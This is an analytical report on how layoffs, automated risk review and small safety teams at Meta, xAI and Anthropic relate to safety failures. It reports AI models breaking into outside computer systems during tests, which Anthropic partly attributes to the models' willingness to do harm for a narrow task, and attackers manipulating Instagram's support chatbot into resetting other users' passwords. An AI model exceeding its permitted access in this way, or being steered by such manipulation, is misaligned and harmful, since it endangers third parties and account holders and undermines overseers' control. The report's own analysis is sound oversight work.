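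Companies that did not copy Meta's restructuring had similar trouble. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify had to review its quality and reliability controls after its engineers used AI to more than double their monthly code changes. The company changed its testing, its monitoring of running systems and its ability to undo bad changes. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, cites data from more than 500 organisations in which code output rose 37% while developers' experience of their work got worse. Orosz said the engineers Meta was reassigning included infrastructure and security engineers, who might have strengthened similar controls there.

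The timing of the incidents also weakens the case that the layoffs caused them. Meta's infrastructure teams had flagged signs of unreliability as early as March, before the compulsory transfers and two months before the layoffs. Neither The Next Web nor Politis dates the 40% and 70% figures. If they cover a period that ended in the spring, the May layoffs explain none of the rise. However, Meta had already made smaller cuts, to 10–15% of its Reality Labs division in January and about 700 jobs across at least five divisions in March, according to Quartz (2026). Some teams had also been working in pods since 2025.

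Low morale may have contributed too. Favourable answers in Meta's staff survey fell from 74% to 55%, and many employees believed they were training their own replacements. These employees may still do careful work out of professional pride, but they have less reason to volunteer for tedious, unrewarded checking.

The volume of AI-written code probably explains more of the rise in incidents than the size of the teams, but the two are hard to separate because Meta shrank its teams partly because it expected agents to do the work. Meta could test this by comparing units that adopted pods with units that did not. If both groups used agents about equally and incidents rose much more in the pods, small teams would be the more likely cause. The comparison could still be misleading if the managers who chose pods were also the most enthusiastic about AI.

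### The Instagram account-recovery failure

Individual incidents are more useful than an annual total for tracing causes, but most of Meta's offer few clues. In June Business Insider (2026) reported that the company had failed to secure data from software that tracked employees' computer activity. The restructuring created this risk, since Meta was collecting the data to train agents, but that doesn't show that a lack of staff caused the mistake. The breach reported in *Meta Says Hackers Took Code, Personal Data of 1,500 in GitHub Breach* (Kovacs, 2026) could also have happened at a well-staffed company. Meta disclosed in October that hackers had used stolen credentials to take source code and the personal data of 1,500 people, mostly its own US employees.

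The failure of Instagram's account recovery is a better test because Meta published the dates. Meta introduced an AI support chatbot in March 2026, and hackers found that they could manipulate it into helping them reset other people's passwords. At the end of May they defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and the US Space Force's Chief Master Sergeant with pro-Iranian messages, according to the security news site Krebs on Security (2026). Tech Brew's *Meta’s move-fast-and-break-morale era* reports that they took over thousands of accounts. Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026), which the company sent to users on 12 June, gave no number. It told them that an intruder might have read their direct messages and seen their contact details and date of birth. The hackers said the method failed on accounts that required a second proof of identity.

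Orosz lists this failure among the outcomes of Meta's layoffs and reassignments. The sequence of events supports only part of that claim.

| Date in 2026 | Staffing | Account recovery |
|---|---|---|
| March | Applied AI invites volunteers | Meta introduces the chatbot |
| About 9 April | Compulsory transfers begin | |
| 17 April | | Start of the period when accounts were at risk |
| 20 May | Meta lays off about 10% of staff | Accounts have been at risk for 33 days |
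| 31 May | | Instructions spread online; end of the period at risk |

The flaw was already 33 days old at the time of the layoffs, so they cannot have created it. They could have delayed its discovery, but only during the last 11 of its 44 days. Meta fixed the problem quickly once instructions for the attack were circulating publicly. Any delay was in noticing the quieter misuse in the weeks before. An understaffed security team might well miss an unusual pattern of password resets, but a full team might also miss it if the early attackers took only a few valuable accounts.

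The compulsory transfers remain a possible cause because they began about eight days before the flaw's first known date. An engineer who understood account recovery might have left for Applied AI just before colleagues changed the system, or a reviewer might have taken over someone else's work and checked the change too quickly. But there is no public evidence that anyone responsible for account recovery had moved by 17 April. Eight days is also a short time for a transfer to lead to a faulty release, though the absence of a single reviewer would be enough to cause one.

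Meta told users that a bug "may have enabled" intruders to reset passwords between the two dates. 17 April could be the day the bug appeared or the day of the earliest suspicious reset Meta found. If the bug appeared that day, a change made after the chatbot's launch probably introduced it. If not, it could date from the launch in March, when Saba was still asking for volunteers, in which case the compulsory transfers could not have caused it either.

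The decision to let a chatbot handle account recovery may matter more than any of these staff changes. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that attackers can trick a chatbot much as they trick human support staff, and that he expected many more such attacks. Meta had a good reason to want the chatbot, because Instagram users locked out of their accounts could wait weeks for help. But a tool that controls access to accounts needs thorough testing by people trying to abuse it, and a good pre-release review should have caught this flaw however many engineers worked on the product. Meta had also been cutting its risk review organisation and automating many risk review decisions, which may also have contributed.

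Meta's records could settle much of this by showing who worked on account recovery in March and in May, who approved the faulty change, and when the first internal warning arrived. If the usual reviewer had moved to Applied AI a week before the change, there would be a strong case for blaming the transfers. If the team was intact, the failure would look like the result of releasing a badly designed product too soon.

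### Safety staff for Meta's frontier models

Protecting Instagram accounts is different work from testing whether Meta's most advanced models are dangerous. Most coverage of the restructuring focused on product and infrastructure engineers, and it is unclear how many people test the frontier models or whom they report to. Axios lists the October 2025 cuts by group, not by type of job, so the 600 may or may not have included safety researchers. Any who worked in FAIR could have lost their jobs, while any in TBD Lab kept theirs but worked beside the people under the most pressure to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic.

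Responsibility for the models is also split. Wang's division builds them, while Applied AI, which produces training data and tests for them, reports to Bosworth. The tests Saba described were meant to speed up development, and such tests usually measure whether an agent finished its task. A safety test also has to check what the agent did along the way, including whether it went beyond what the user had allowed. Someone has to ask engineers to build safety tests as well, though they could use much the same tools for both.

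In June Meta appointed Dawn Song, a computer scientist known for computer security research, as vice president of AI research. Hale (2026) reports in *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents* that Song wants agents that are "economically valuable" and that add to what people can do without replacing them. A security researcher should understand how attackers might abuse such agents, so the appointment may help safety research at Meta. However, a head of research may not have the authority to delay a release.

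Meta released its newest model, Muse Spark, in April, the month the compulsory transfers began. It then repeatedly delayed the version that outside developers could build on, according to Tech Brew. As with Google's late Gemini model, the delays do not show that safety staff had the power to delay a release.

Some of the testing happens outside the company. In August Meta disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet and broken into a third party's service during cybersecurity tests by Irregular, an independent firm Meta had hired (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*). An outside firm is a useful safeguard against the loss of internal testers because it keeps its own staff and managers when Meta reorganises. It still needs people inside Meta to give it the right version of a model, answer its questions and act on what it finds.

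## Meta's replacement of manual risk review with automated decisions

As Meta shrank its engineering teams, it also changed who checked their work. Until 2025, human assessors had to approve new features on Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp before launch, checking whether they might expose private information, harm children or spread false claims. Under the new process, software handles most of these reviews, and the team that built a feature usually confirms that it is ready. In October 2025 Meta also cut more than 100 jobs in the organisation that employed the assessors.

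### The old and new procedures

*Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), a report for the US broadcaster NPR, used internal documents to describe Meta's plan to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, told staff in March 2025 that the company was "empowering product teams", and the roll-out sped up in April and May.

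| Step | Old procedure | New procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the change | Staff gather information and fill in forms | The product team completes a questionnaire |
| Find the risks | Human assessors | An automated system, usually at once |
| Set requirements | Human assessors | The same system |
| Clear the launch | Human assessors | The product team confirms that it has met the requirements |

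Suppose a team wants Instagram to suggest events near the user. Under the old procedure, an assessor might have asked how long the feature stores people's locations and whether a stranger could use it to find a teenager. Under the new procedure, the team reports that the feature uses location data, and the system lists requirements, such as deleting the data when a user asks. The team builds the deletion tool, confirms that it has done so and launches the feature. The review covers the danger from strangers only if someone has already written a rule about it or a person reviews the case.

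Meta both automated the search for known risks and moved the decision to launch from the assessors to the product team. A company could automate the search and still let assessors block a launch. Meta had begun to weaken the assessors' authority by February 2025, according to The Information's *Meta Curbs Privacy Teams' Sway Over Product Releases*. An internal post gave privacy teams less power to delay launches and gave product teams the final say over which privacy risks were acceptable. Executives had complained that the reviews slowed launches.

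### Meta's reply to NPR

Meta objected to NPR's account. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, responded in *Meta's risk evolution* (2025), an interview published by the IAPP, a professional association for people who work on privacy. According to the IAPP's summary, Sherman said "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He said people write the rules in advance and a system applies them, so staff don't have to remember each one. Anything the system flags or the rules don't cover goes to a person.

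Sherman nevertheless confirmed much of NPR's description, including the questionnaire and the instant decision. NPR and Sherman also gave broadly similar lists of the areas involved. NPR reported that Meta was considering automated reviews for AI safety, risks to young people and "integrity", a category that includes violent content and falsehoods. Sherman said the process would start with privacy, AI governance, youth protection, and safety and security. Neither said whether the process includes testing Meta's frontier models for dangerous capabilities.

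The accounts conflict over how risky the automated decisions are. Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", while NPR's documents listed sensitive subjects. Both could be right, because some changes in sensitive areas are trivial. Moving a button in the settings of teenagers' accounts is probably low-risk, whereas letting strangers message those teenagers is not. However, NPR also reported that the system would handle most approvals of critical updates to Meta's algorithms and changes to how people can share content. It seems unlikely that all of those are low-risk.

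NPR's and Sherman's accounts also conflict over the role of AI. Ordinary software can apply a rule about deleting location data, but something must first determine from the team's answers that the rule is relevant. Sherman did not say how much of this an AI model does. Meta later described a larger role for AI. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Protti (2026) wrote that AI was at the core of the programme and did a first pass in most cases, while experts double-checked for accuracy. The goal was to make manual processes "the fallback — not the default". This is closer to NPR's description than to Sherman's, although Protti did not say whether the experts double-check every case.

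Sherman's assurance that humans were "still very much in control" also doesn't specify which humans, and it would be true even if most of them were product managers with launch deadlines.

### The case for automation

There is a strong case for automating routine reviews. Meta (2025) reported reviewing an average of 1,400 products, features and data practices a month. Meta's *Privacy progress update* now gives a figure of 1,800, or about 85 every working day, though this may cover a wider range of reviews. Nobody can debate 85 changes a day thoughtfully, and many of them probably raise the same few questions. Applying a written rule gives the same answer to a question each time, whereas two assessors may disagree. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told Allyn and Bond that a company needs more AI if it wants both speed and quality, although she also wanted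 people to check the systems.

Automated review can also start earlier, which should reduce the last-minute consultations that Ali and colleagues described. Protti says Meta's system scans proposals and code while engineers are still writing them, when faults take less work to fix. Unlike a single approval meeting, it can continue checking after launch.

The manual system also had serious faults. Protiviti, a consulting firm that assessed Facebook's privacy programme in 2021, found gaps that needed "substantial additional work" (Swift, 2021, *Facebook's 'comprehensive' privacy improvements after US FTC order had 'gaps and weaknesses'*). In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said the deficiencies its assessor had identified posed substantial risks to the public, according to the FTC's summary. Protiviti also observed that nearly all effective privacy programmes make product teams responsible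 for daily controls. This supports part of Meta's change, but the same assessment called for stronger independent oversight, so it is a poor argument for giving product teams the final decision.

The best argument for automation is that it gives experts more time for difficult cases. Suppose 100 assessors handle 1,000 reviews a month, or ten each, and software takes over 900 of those reviews. Even if the company dismisses 40 assessors, the other 60 have fewer than two reviews each. The real gain in time would be smaller, because difficult reviews already took longer than easy ones. It also depends on the difficult reviews being among the 100 that reach the assessors.

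### Who decides that a case is new or complex

NPR reported that product teams now decide whether to request a manual review, except perhaps in some cases involving new risks. In Sherman's account, the system makes more of these decisions. Meta's progress update adds that senior experts consider new products that existing requirements may not cover, including certain AI features, and then turn their decisions into rules. All three accounts can be true if the system sends some cases to people and product teams can send others. But in each, a lot depends on how the product team describes its own product.

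A team that wants a chatbot to remember its conversations with teenagers could describe this as a new way of storing intimate information or as an update to an existing chat feature. Both descriptions would be true, but the first might lead to weeks of expert review and the second to an instant decision. The case could avoid review without anyone lying, because people under pressure to launch may find the second description more natural.

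Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers "are not privacy experts" and that Meta does not primarily evaluate them on privacy. Meta evaluates product teams partly on how quickly they launch products. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks".

Meta's progress update says that privacy is a core component of engineers' performance evaluations. This should help, but managers notice a late launch immediately and may never learn of a risk that the team left off a form. Automated code scans are probably a better safeguard, because they do not rely on the team's answers. A scan can detect that a feature reads someone's location, but it is less likely to detect that the feature would be useful to a violent former partner. For this reason, *Does Meta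 Care About User Safety*, from the US privacy advocacy group EPIC, argues that assessors need to understand who will use a product and in what circumstances.

### What audits could catch

Meta told NPR that it audits the automated decisions. Much depends on those audits even when the system is accurate, as a hypothetical example shows.

Suppose the system decides 18,000 cases a year, 900 of them have a serious problem, and it catches 98% of those. It misses 18 a year, or about one every three weeks. If human assessors caught 95%, they would miss 45, and automation would be a clear improvement. If they caught 99%, they would miss nine, and automation would double the number of serious problems that reach users.

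If auditors checked a random 5% of the 18,000 decisions and recognised every missed problem they saw, they would find about one of the 18 on average. There is roughly a 40% chance (0.95 to the power of 18) that they would find none, so a clean audit would be weak evidence that the system works. They could find more by concentrating on riskier products, such as those for children.

Audits work best against errors that the system repeats. If one bad rule caused all 18 misses, an auditor who found a single case could have the rule corrected and trace the others. Scattered human mistakes are harder to trace. But an auditor who only checks each decision against the questionnaire and the rules will miss false answers and bad rules.

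EPIC similarly argues that automation cannot make up for flawed policies. It points out that Meta changed its limits for chatbots only after news outlets reported that the chatbots had engaged in sexual conversations with minors. To catch a bad policy, auditors would have to test the product itself and be free to question the policy. Even then, a missed problem may already have harmed users, because people audit low-risk updates only after the AI review. Meta's public accounts do not include the share of decisions it audits or the auditors' findings.

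### The job cuts of October 2025

On 22 October 2025 Protti told the risk organisation in a memo that Meta did not need "as many roles in some areas" because it had invested in standard processes and internal technology. He did not say how many roles would be cut, according to GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce*. The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025) cites a New York Times report of more than 100 cuts, which insiders said fell mostly on people who reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks.

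Protti said automation had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes". The Week mentions another likely reason for the change, executives' frustration with the risk team for slowing product development. Both could have played a part, since an executive who is tired of delays has a motive to believe that the faster system is also more accurate.

It is unclear what share of its assessors Meta lost. The company says thousands of people work on privacy and other risks, but this includes staff in legal, policy and product teams. The timing of the cuts is more worrying than the number, because they came only seven months after Protti's post about empowering product teams, before Meta could have seen a full year of results. If audits later show that people were better at some of these reviews, Meta will have to hire and train new assessors.

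### What regulators require

Meta cannot abolish privacy reviews, because the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020), part of a $5 billion settlement, requires it to review each new or modified product, service or practice before introducing it. The review must cover privacy risks, safeguards, and whether users receive enough notice and, if necessary, give consent. Meta must also write a report on changes that present a material risk, including products aimed at minors or involving health or biometric information. The report must list any known safeguards that Meta decided not to use and explain why.

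The order does not require a person to carry out each review, so automation does not by itself breach it. It is less clear that an instant reply to a questionnaire assesses a product's risks, especially if the product is for children. The order protects only users' personal information, so Meta could drop its reviews of misinformation or AI safety without violating it. The order also does not guarantee privacy staff the authority to delay a launch, because a review may end in only a recommendation.

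In 2023 the FTC proposed a much stronger rule. *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from "Monetizing" Minors' Data*, by the US law firm Kelley Drye, explains that under it Meta could not have released anything new or modified until an independent assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy programme had no material gaps. Meta was still contesting the FTC's role in November 2026, when its lawyer argued that only a federal court has jurisdiction over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

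In June 2025 a group of British charities and experts asked Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act, to declare that mainly automated risk assessments would not normally meet the Act's standard of "suitable and sufficient". Their letter, *Risk assessment processes and the Online Safety Act* (Molly Rose Foundation, 2025), described automation of the sensitive areas as Meta's settled intention, although NPR had reported only that Meta was considering it. Ofcom said it was reviewing the concerns, and that the staff who complete, review and approve a risk assessment must sign it (Figueiredo, 2025, *Meta denies using AI in risk decisions after UK groups raise concern*). Signing makes somebody answerable for the decision, but it doesn't ensure that they have read the assessment carefully.

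According to NPR's documents, decisions and oversight for the European Union remained with Meta's headquarters in Ireland. If the Irish office kept more human review than Meta used elsewhere, the company could compare similar features inside and outside the EU to see which process missed more problems.

### Results so far

Protti wrote in March 2026 that "the results are clear" and that automated review was delivering "dramatically better outcomes". He gave no figures for missed problems before or after the change.

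Meta has published such figures for content moderation, the separate job of deciding whether users' posts break its rules. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its newest AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. Employees told the Guardian that the systems often misunderstood nuance and that some teams had lost up to half their staff. We can infer little about risk review from either the figures or the complaints, because judging an existing post is quite different from predicting how people might misuse a new feature.

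Court cases have not tested the new process either. Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial* reports that a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in October 2026, but that ruling was about false public statements on data privacy. The public also does not know what kind of review Meta gave the Instagram support chatbot that hackers exploited in 2026.

The FTC order should eventually produce better evidence. Every two years an independent assessor must examine the privacy programme, and it cannot rely mainly on what Meta's managers tell it. It also receives a quarterly list of all privacy decisions, which could contain more than 5,000 at the current rate. The first assessment covered the six months to April 2021. If the schedule has not changed, the current period began in April 2025, as the automation was spreading, and the assessment is due by about June 2027. The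 public may learn little from it, because Facebook and the FTC redacted the specific weaknesses in the 2021 assessment before releasing it.

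## xAI: a company of engineers with few safety staff

xAI, the Elon Musk company that develops the Grok chatbot, seems never to have built a large review organisation like the one Meta had to cut back to give its product teams the final say. Musk founded xAI in 2023, years behind OpenAI and Google, and hired top engineers to catch up. xAI is an example of how safety work can go at a company that started with a flat structure instead of reorganising into one. The effect of that structure is hard to isolate because Musk also wanted Grok to be edgier than its rivals, and even a large safety team might not have changed his mind.

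### Only engineers

On 29 July 2025 an xAI employee advertised for "researchers and engineers". Musk replied that the company was deleting the distinction, which he called a disguised "two-tier engineering system". According to NDTV, he wrote "There are only engineers" and called "researcher" a relic of academia. Staff can still do research without the title, and dropping it may remove some snobbery. But xAI is also signalling that it values staff for what they build, which is awkward for someone whose most useful result may be a reason not to release something.

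xAI worked fast, releasing Grok 3 in February 2025 and Grok 4 less than five months later. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin's Washington Post investigation, *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, reports that Musk sometimes slept at the office and that work regularly ran into nights and weekends. He also championed a new measure of success, "user active seconds", which tracked how long people spent talking to Grok.

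Musk merged xAI with his social network X in March 2025 and with his rocket company, SpaceX, in early February 2026. Days after the second merger, he divided xAI into four groups: one for the chatbot and voice, one for coding, one for images and video, and one for Macrohard, a project meant to imitate whole companies with AI agents. "What matters is velocity and acceleration," he told staff, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). He wrote on X that the change would "improve speed of execution" and had required "parting ways with some people" (Oreskovic, *Elon Musk reorgs xAI amid talent X-odus*, 2026).

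Six of the original 12 founders had already left by 11 February, according to Nolan (2026) in *X-odus*. They included Jimmy Ba, who had led research and safety and left on 10 February. By mid-March nine of the 11 founders other than Musk had left, and Macrohard had reportedly paused because its new leader was among them, according to Fortune (2026). Few of the departing founders gave safety as a reason. The SpaceX merger had made many employees richer, and one former employee wrote that all AI laboratories were building the same thing "and it's boring".

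### Safety staff and safety documents

Sources told Siddiqui and colleagues that xAI's AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. The team's job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons. Others also did safety work, including teams at X and a few senior leaders responsible for product safety and the model's behaviour. Three of these leaders announced in early December 2025 that they were leaving.

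A team of three, each working 220 days a year, has roughly 660 person-days. In 2025 xAI launched Grok 3, Grok 4, a cheaper version called Grok 4 Fast, a set of AI companions, and image editing on X. If the team had done nothing but review these five launches, it could have spent about 132 person-days on each. xAI was also writing its first safety framework that year.

| Date | Safety staff | Safety documents |
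|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Two or three for most of the year | Draft framework with blank thresholds |
| July 2025 | | Grok 4 released without a system card |
| August 2025 | | First final framework and first model card |
| December 2025 | Three senior leaders announce departures | Revised framework |
| February 2026 | Ba leaves; no safety team on the new chart | |
| April 2026 | Recruitment under way since the winter | Grok 4.20 system card |
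| June 2026 | Number unknown | Current framework |

xAI was publishing more about safety while it was losing the people who led the work. In February, its *RMF Draft* (2025) gave the limits for dangerous knowledge as "X%", with examples, and left the real numbers for later. Under the final version, published on 20 August, xAI (2025) could release a model only if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and was dishonest less than half the time on a test that pressures models to lie. The essay *xAI’s new safety framework is dreadful*, on the forum LessWrong, argues that the framework did very little to reduce risk.

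xAI (2025) revised the framework on 31 December, and the current version took effect on 30 June 2026. Under it, xAI (2026) will release a model to the public only after judging its risks acceptable, which is a clearer condition than before. But the two numerical limits have gone, and the section on governance is two sentences long. xAI assigns "risk owners" to particular dangers without naming them, and does not specify who decides that a risk is acceptable or whether that person can overrule Musk.

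xAI also released Grok 4 without a system card. Nolan (2025) criticised this in July 2025 in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, and xAI published a card more than a month after the launch. An adviser said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders could not see the results at the time. Microsoft's *Grok 4* page for customers who rent the model warns that it scored lower on safety tests than other models Microsoft had evaluated and offered in the same way. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers malicious use, loss of control, weapons, hacking and manipulation.

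Somebody at xAI was therefore still running safety tests in April 2026, two months after a former employee said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company". The former employee, one of two anonymous sources quoted in *What’s behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (Field, 2026), also said that engineers put changes straight into the live product, and that for a long time no human reviewed them. The other source called safety "a dead org", said xAI had let the safety team go, and described a company-wide group chat that included Musk, where staff settled many decisions about what to ship. Both sources were unhappy with the company's direction, so "zero" is probably an exaggeration. Their descriptions of the release process are more specific and more believable, especially as Siddiqui and colleagues had separately found a tiny team.

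Musk answered that "everyone's job is safety", according to MEXC's *Everyone's job is safety* (2026). This is an extreme form of the argument for embedding safety staff. Engineers who feel responsible for safety are better than engineers who leave it to another department, but embedded safety staff have time set aside for the work. At Microsoft and Meta, product teams that share responsibility for safety also have central rules and at least some specialists to consult. An xAI engineer with a deadline and no specialist to ask would have to notice the danger alone and then argue against shipping in a chat with the owner.

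Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, has made similar claims under his own name. He alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to give its leaders a presentation about safety, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). Kim sued in June 2026, days before SpaceX's stock market listing. He says he had warned that Grok might promote discrimination and spread information about weapons of mass destruction. xAI and SpaceX had not commented when 凤凰网's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026) covered the complaint. The court has yet to test these allegations, but some should be easy to check because the presentation and the meeting invitation would have left records.

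### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks in public replies on X. The cause was a change to its system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a user's message. The Washington Post's *X ordered its Grok chatbot to ‘tell like it is.’* (2025) links the posts to an instruction to be blunt. xAI apologised on 12 July. It said the faulty instructions had been live for 16 hours and had made Grok echo users' extremist posts, and that the underlying model was not the cause.

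This was at least the third problem with Grok's prompt that year. In February an employee had told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Users spotted the instruction because xAI lets people read the prompts. Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder, said the company removed it at once, that Musk was not involved, and that "the system is working as it should" (Fortune (2025)). In May, after another unauthorised change made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, xAI promised that employees would no longer be able to change the prompt without review.

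xAI should therefore have had a review in place by July. It has not shown who approved the new instructions or how they were tested. Either nobody reviewed the change or the review missed a fault that ordinary users found within hours. One person could have tried the new instructions on a few hundred hostile posts in an afternoon, and this would probably have exposed the fault. Testing the model without the new instructions would not have helped, because the fault was in the instructions.

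xAI released Grok 4 the day after the posts. Regulators did little compared with their response in 2026. A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts, mainly for insulting the country's president. The US constitution protects most hateful speech. Nate Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told the Post that broad limits on what AI tools say would conflict with that protection, although a company might be liable if its chatbot defamed someone.

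### The sexualised images of 2025 and 2026

The second failure built up over most of a year. xAI had told staff on several teams to skip sexual material when they labelled data, so that Grok would not learn to produce it, but it had dropped that rule by summer 2025. An employee who worked on the image generator told Siddiqui and colleagues that users had often asked Grok to "undress" someone since the spring, and that it complied about 90% of the time. In June a post on X complaining about this got more than 27 million views.

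In December xAI built its image-editing tools into X, so anyone with an account could alter a stranger's photograph in public. The abuse surged at the end of the month. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images from 29 December to 8 January, or over 11,000 an hour, and that about 23,000 of the images appeared to show children. *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Fiasco* (Salvaggio, 2026) cites another analysis that put the rate at about 6,700 an hour. Both figures are estimates, but even the lower one is far more than human moderators could check.

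X's safety teams had repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. They had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact. Their main filter for child abuse material matched images against a database of known ones, so it could not recognise new images from Grok. These risks were foreseeable before December. It isn't known whether anyone formally assessed the risks of the launch, and the three senior leaders best placed to object were leaving that month.

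xAI's first response to the press was "legacy media lies". X then threatened to punish users who made illegal content, and limited image generation to paying accounts. In mid-January, about two weeks after the surge began and seven months after the widely seen complaint, X said that it had blocked the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. PBS's *When AI Harassment Goes Mainstream* quotes the statement, which described the block as global. The Post found that Americans could still make such images in the separate Grok app. Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images" from Grok, that it refused illegal requests, and that the company fixed any successful "hacking" of its prompts immediately.

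The British regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X on 12 January 2026, partly to establish whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes (SCL, *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*, 2026). California's attorney general and the European Commission also opened investigations. The Commission's was still unresolved on 3 December, when Vergnolle (2026) pointed out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect the same week as Vergnolle's article.

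As of December 2025, SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses, partly because of complaints about the images (*SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*). That amount would pay 100 safety staff for five years, even at $1 million each a year.

### Structure or the owner's choices?

The flat structure probably explains most of the July failure. Musk wanted Grok to be provocative, but there is no good evidence that he wanted it to praise Hitler, and the company corrected the fault within a day. A working review process would have served his interests too.

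Deliberate choices did much more to cause the images. Musk pushed for people to spend more time with Grok, xAI released flirtatious companions and loosened its rules on sexual content, and managers failed to act on the undressing problem for months after people had warned them. As the scandal grew, Musk boasted about Grok's rise in the app rankings. Average daily downloads in the first 19 days of January were 72% higher than in the same part of December. French prosecutors suspect that he encouraged the controversy to raise X's value, according to a report Vergnolle cites. More reviewers would have made little difference if the person they advised wanted the opposite of what they recommended.

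xAI's structure still made the images worse. Musk said that Grok should allow nudity only of "imaginary adult humans", which does not require letting users undress real people in images. X's restriction in January shows that blocking such edits was feasible. A competent safety team, consulted early, might have included the block in the December launch without challenging Musk's wish for adult content.

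The two explanations are hard to separate because Musk also chose the structure. He owns enough voting shares to elect most of SpaceX's board, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, so a reviewer he overrules cannot appeal to anyone above him. The answer to Ofcom's question about the risk assessment could help separate them. If X identified the danger before the December launch and went ahead, the owner and his managers knowingly accepted it. If X made no assessment, the missing procedure is a more likely cause. Internal messages could show who received the safety teams' warnings and how they replied. Continued failures of a similar kind after xAI built a large safety team under the same owner would also be informative.

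xAI began recruiting for such a team after the scandal. Its advertisements included an engineer to build systems that detect abuse, spam and threats to children, and a manager to deal with law enforcement. These jobs fit the images scandal better than they fit research on future models. xAI has not published how many people it hired, so it is unknown whether the team is now closer to five or fifty. The June 2026 framework concentrates on weapons, hacking, loss of control and manipulation. It allows staff to add other risks, but sexual images of real people are not on the list.

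## Anthropic: rapid growth at a company founded on safety

Anthropic began with almost the opposite priorities to xAI. Its founders left OpenAI in 2021 and started the company with the stated purpose of developing AI safely. It has also grown very fast. Its initial public offering in November 2026 raised a record $81 billion (Ortutay, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

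Dario Amodei, the chief executive, sees the growth as part of the safety strategy. He describes a "race to the top" in which a company that builds AI responsibly can raise standards across the industry, but only if its models are among the best. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Amodei's October defence of this view against Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate who had cited $500 billion of computing deals and heavy spending on speeding up AI research as reasons to doubt the company. Amodei called these ordinary business and pointed to decisions that had cost Anthropic money, such as strict limits on what its Claude models will say about biology and the delayed release of a model called Mythos.

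Amodei's strategy is hard to judge because almost any increase in speed can count as staying near the front. Judging Anthropic's specific decisions about staff, rules and outside scrutiny is easier.

### How Anthropic organises safety work

Anthropic has separate teams for safety research. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science, and other groups handle security, model monitoring and safeguards against misuse. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, list a review before employees start using a new model, automated monitoring of that use, and limits on what agents can reach. The review matters because a model can help build its successor months before the model reaches customers, or even if it never goes on sale.

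In January 2026 Mike Krieger, the chief product officer, moved to Labs, a unit for experimental products, and Ami Vora took over the main product organisation. In March the company created the Anthropic Institute under Jack Clark, a cofounder who had led its policy work. The institute took in the Frontier Red Team, which studies how dangerous the models' abilities could become, along with researchers on AI's effects on society and the economy. Like Google's transfer of testers to global affairs, this put people who look for dangers in a unit that deals with the outside world. But the institute's main job is research, so its managers have less reason than Google's to dislike an alarming result.

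Dedicated teams did not prevent some serious failures. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that for eleven months Anthropic overlooked a gap in its automated filters for chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests, after an outside firm misconfigured the test environment. The UK's AI Security Institute reported a further incident from its own tests. Anthropic blamed poor operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

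Anthropic had earlier been less frank. According to Calvin's list, it wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later backed away from this claim. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the letter better. The letter left out half of what Anthropic's alignment researchers had found, so employing excellent researchers did not ensure that legislators received a full account.

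The clearest staffing figure dates from November, when Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model's pre-training from November to January* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. The transfer is large for the field, since OpenAI's Superalignment team had about 25 members. But the figure does not show what share of Anthropic's staff work on safety. The transfer increased the number of people doing this work by half if there were already 200 of them, but by a tenth if there were 1,000. The new arrivals will also need time to learn a different job.

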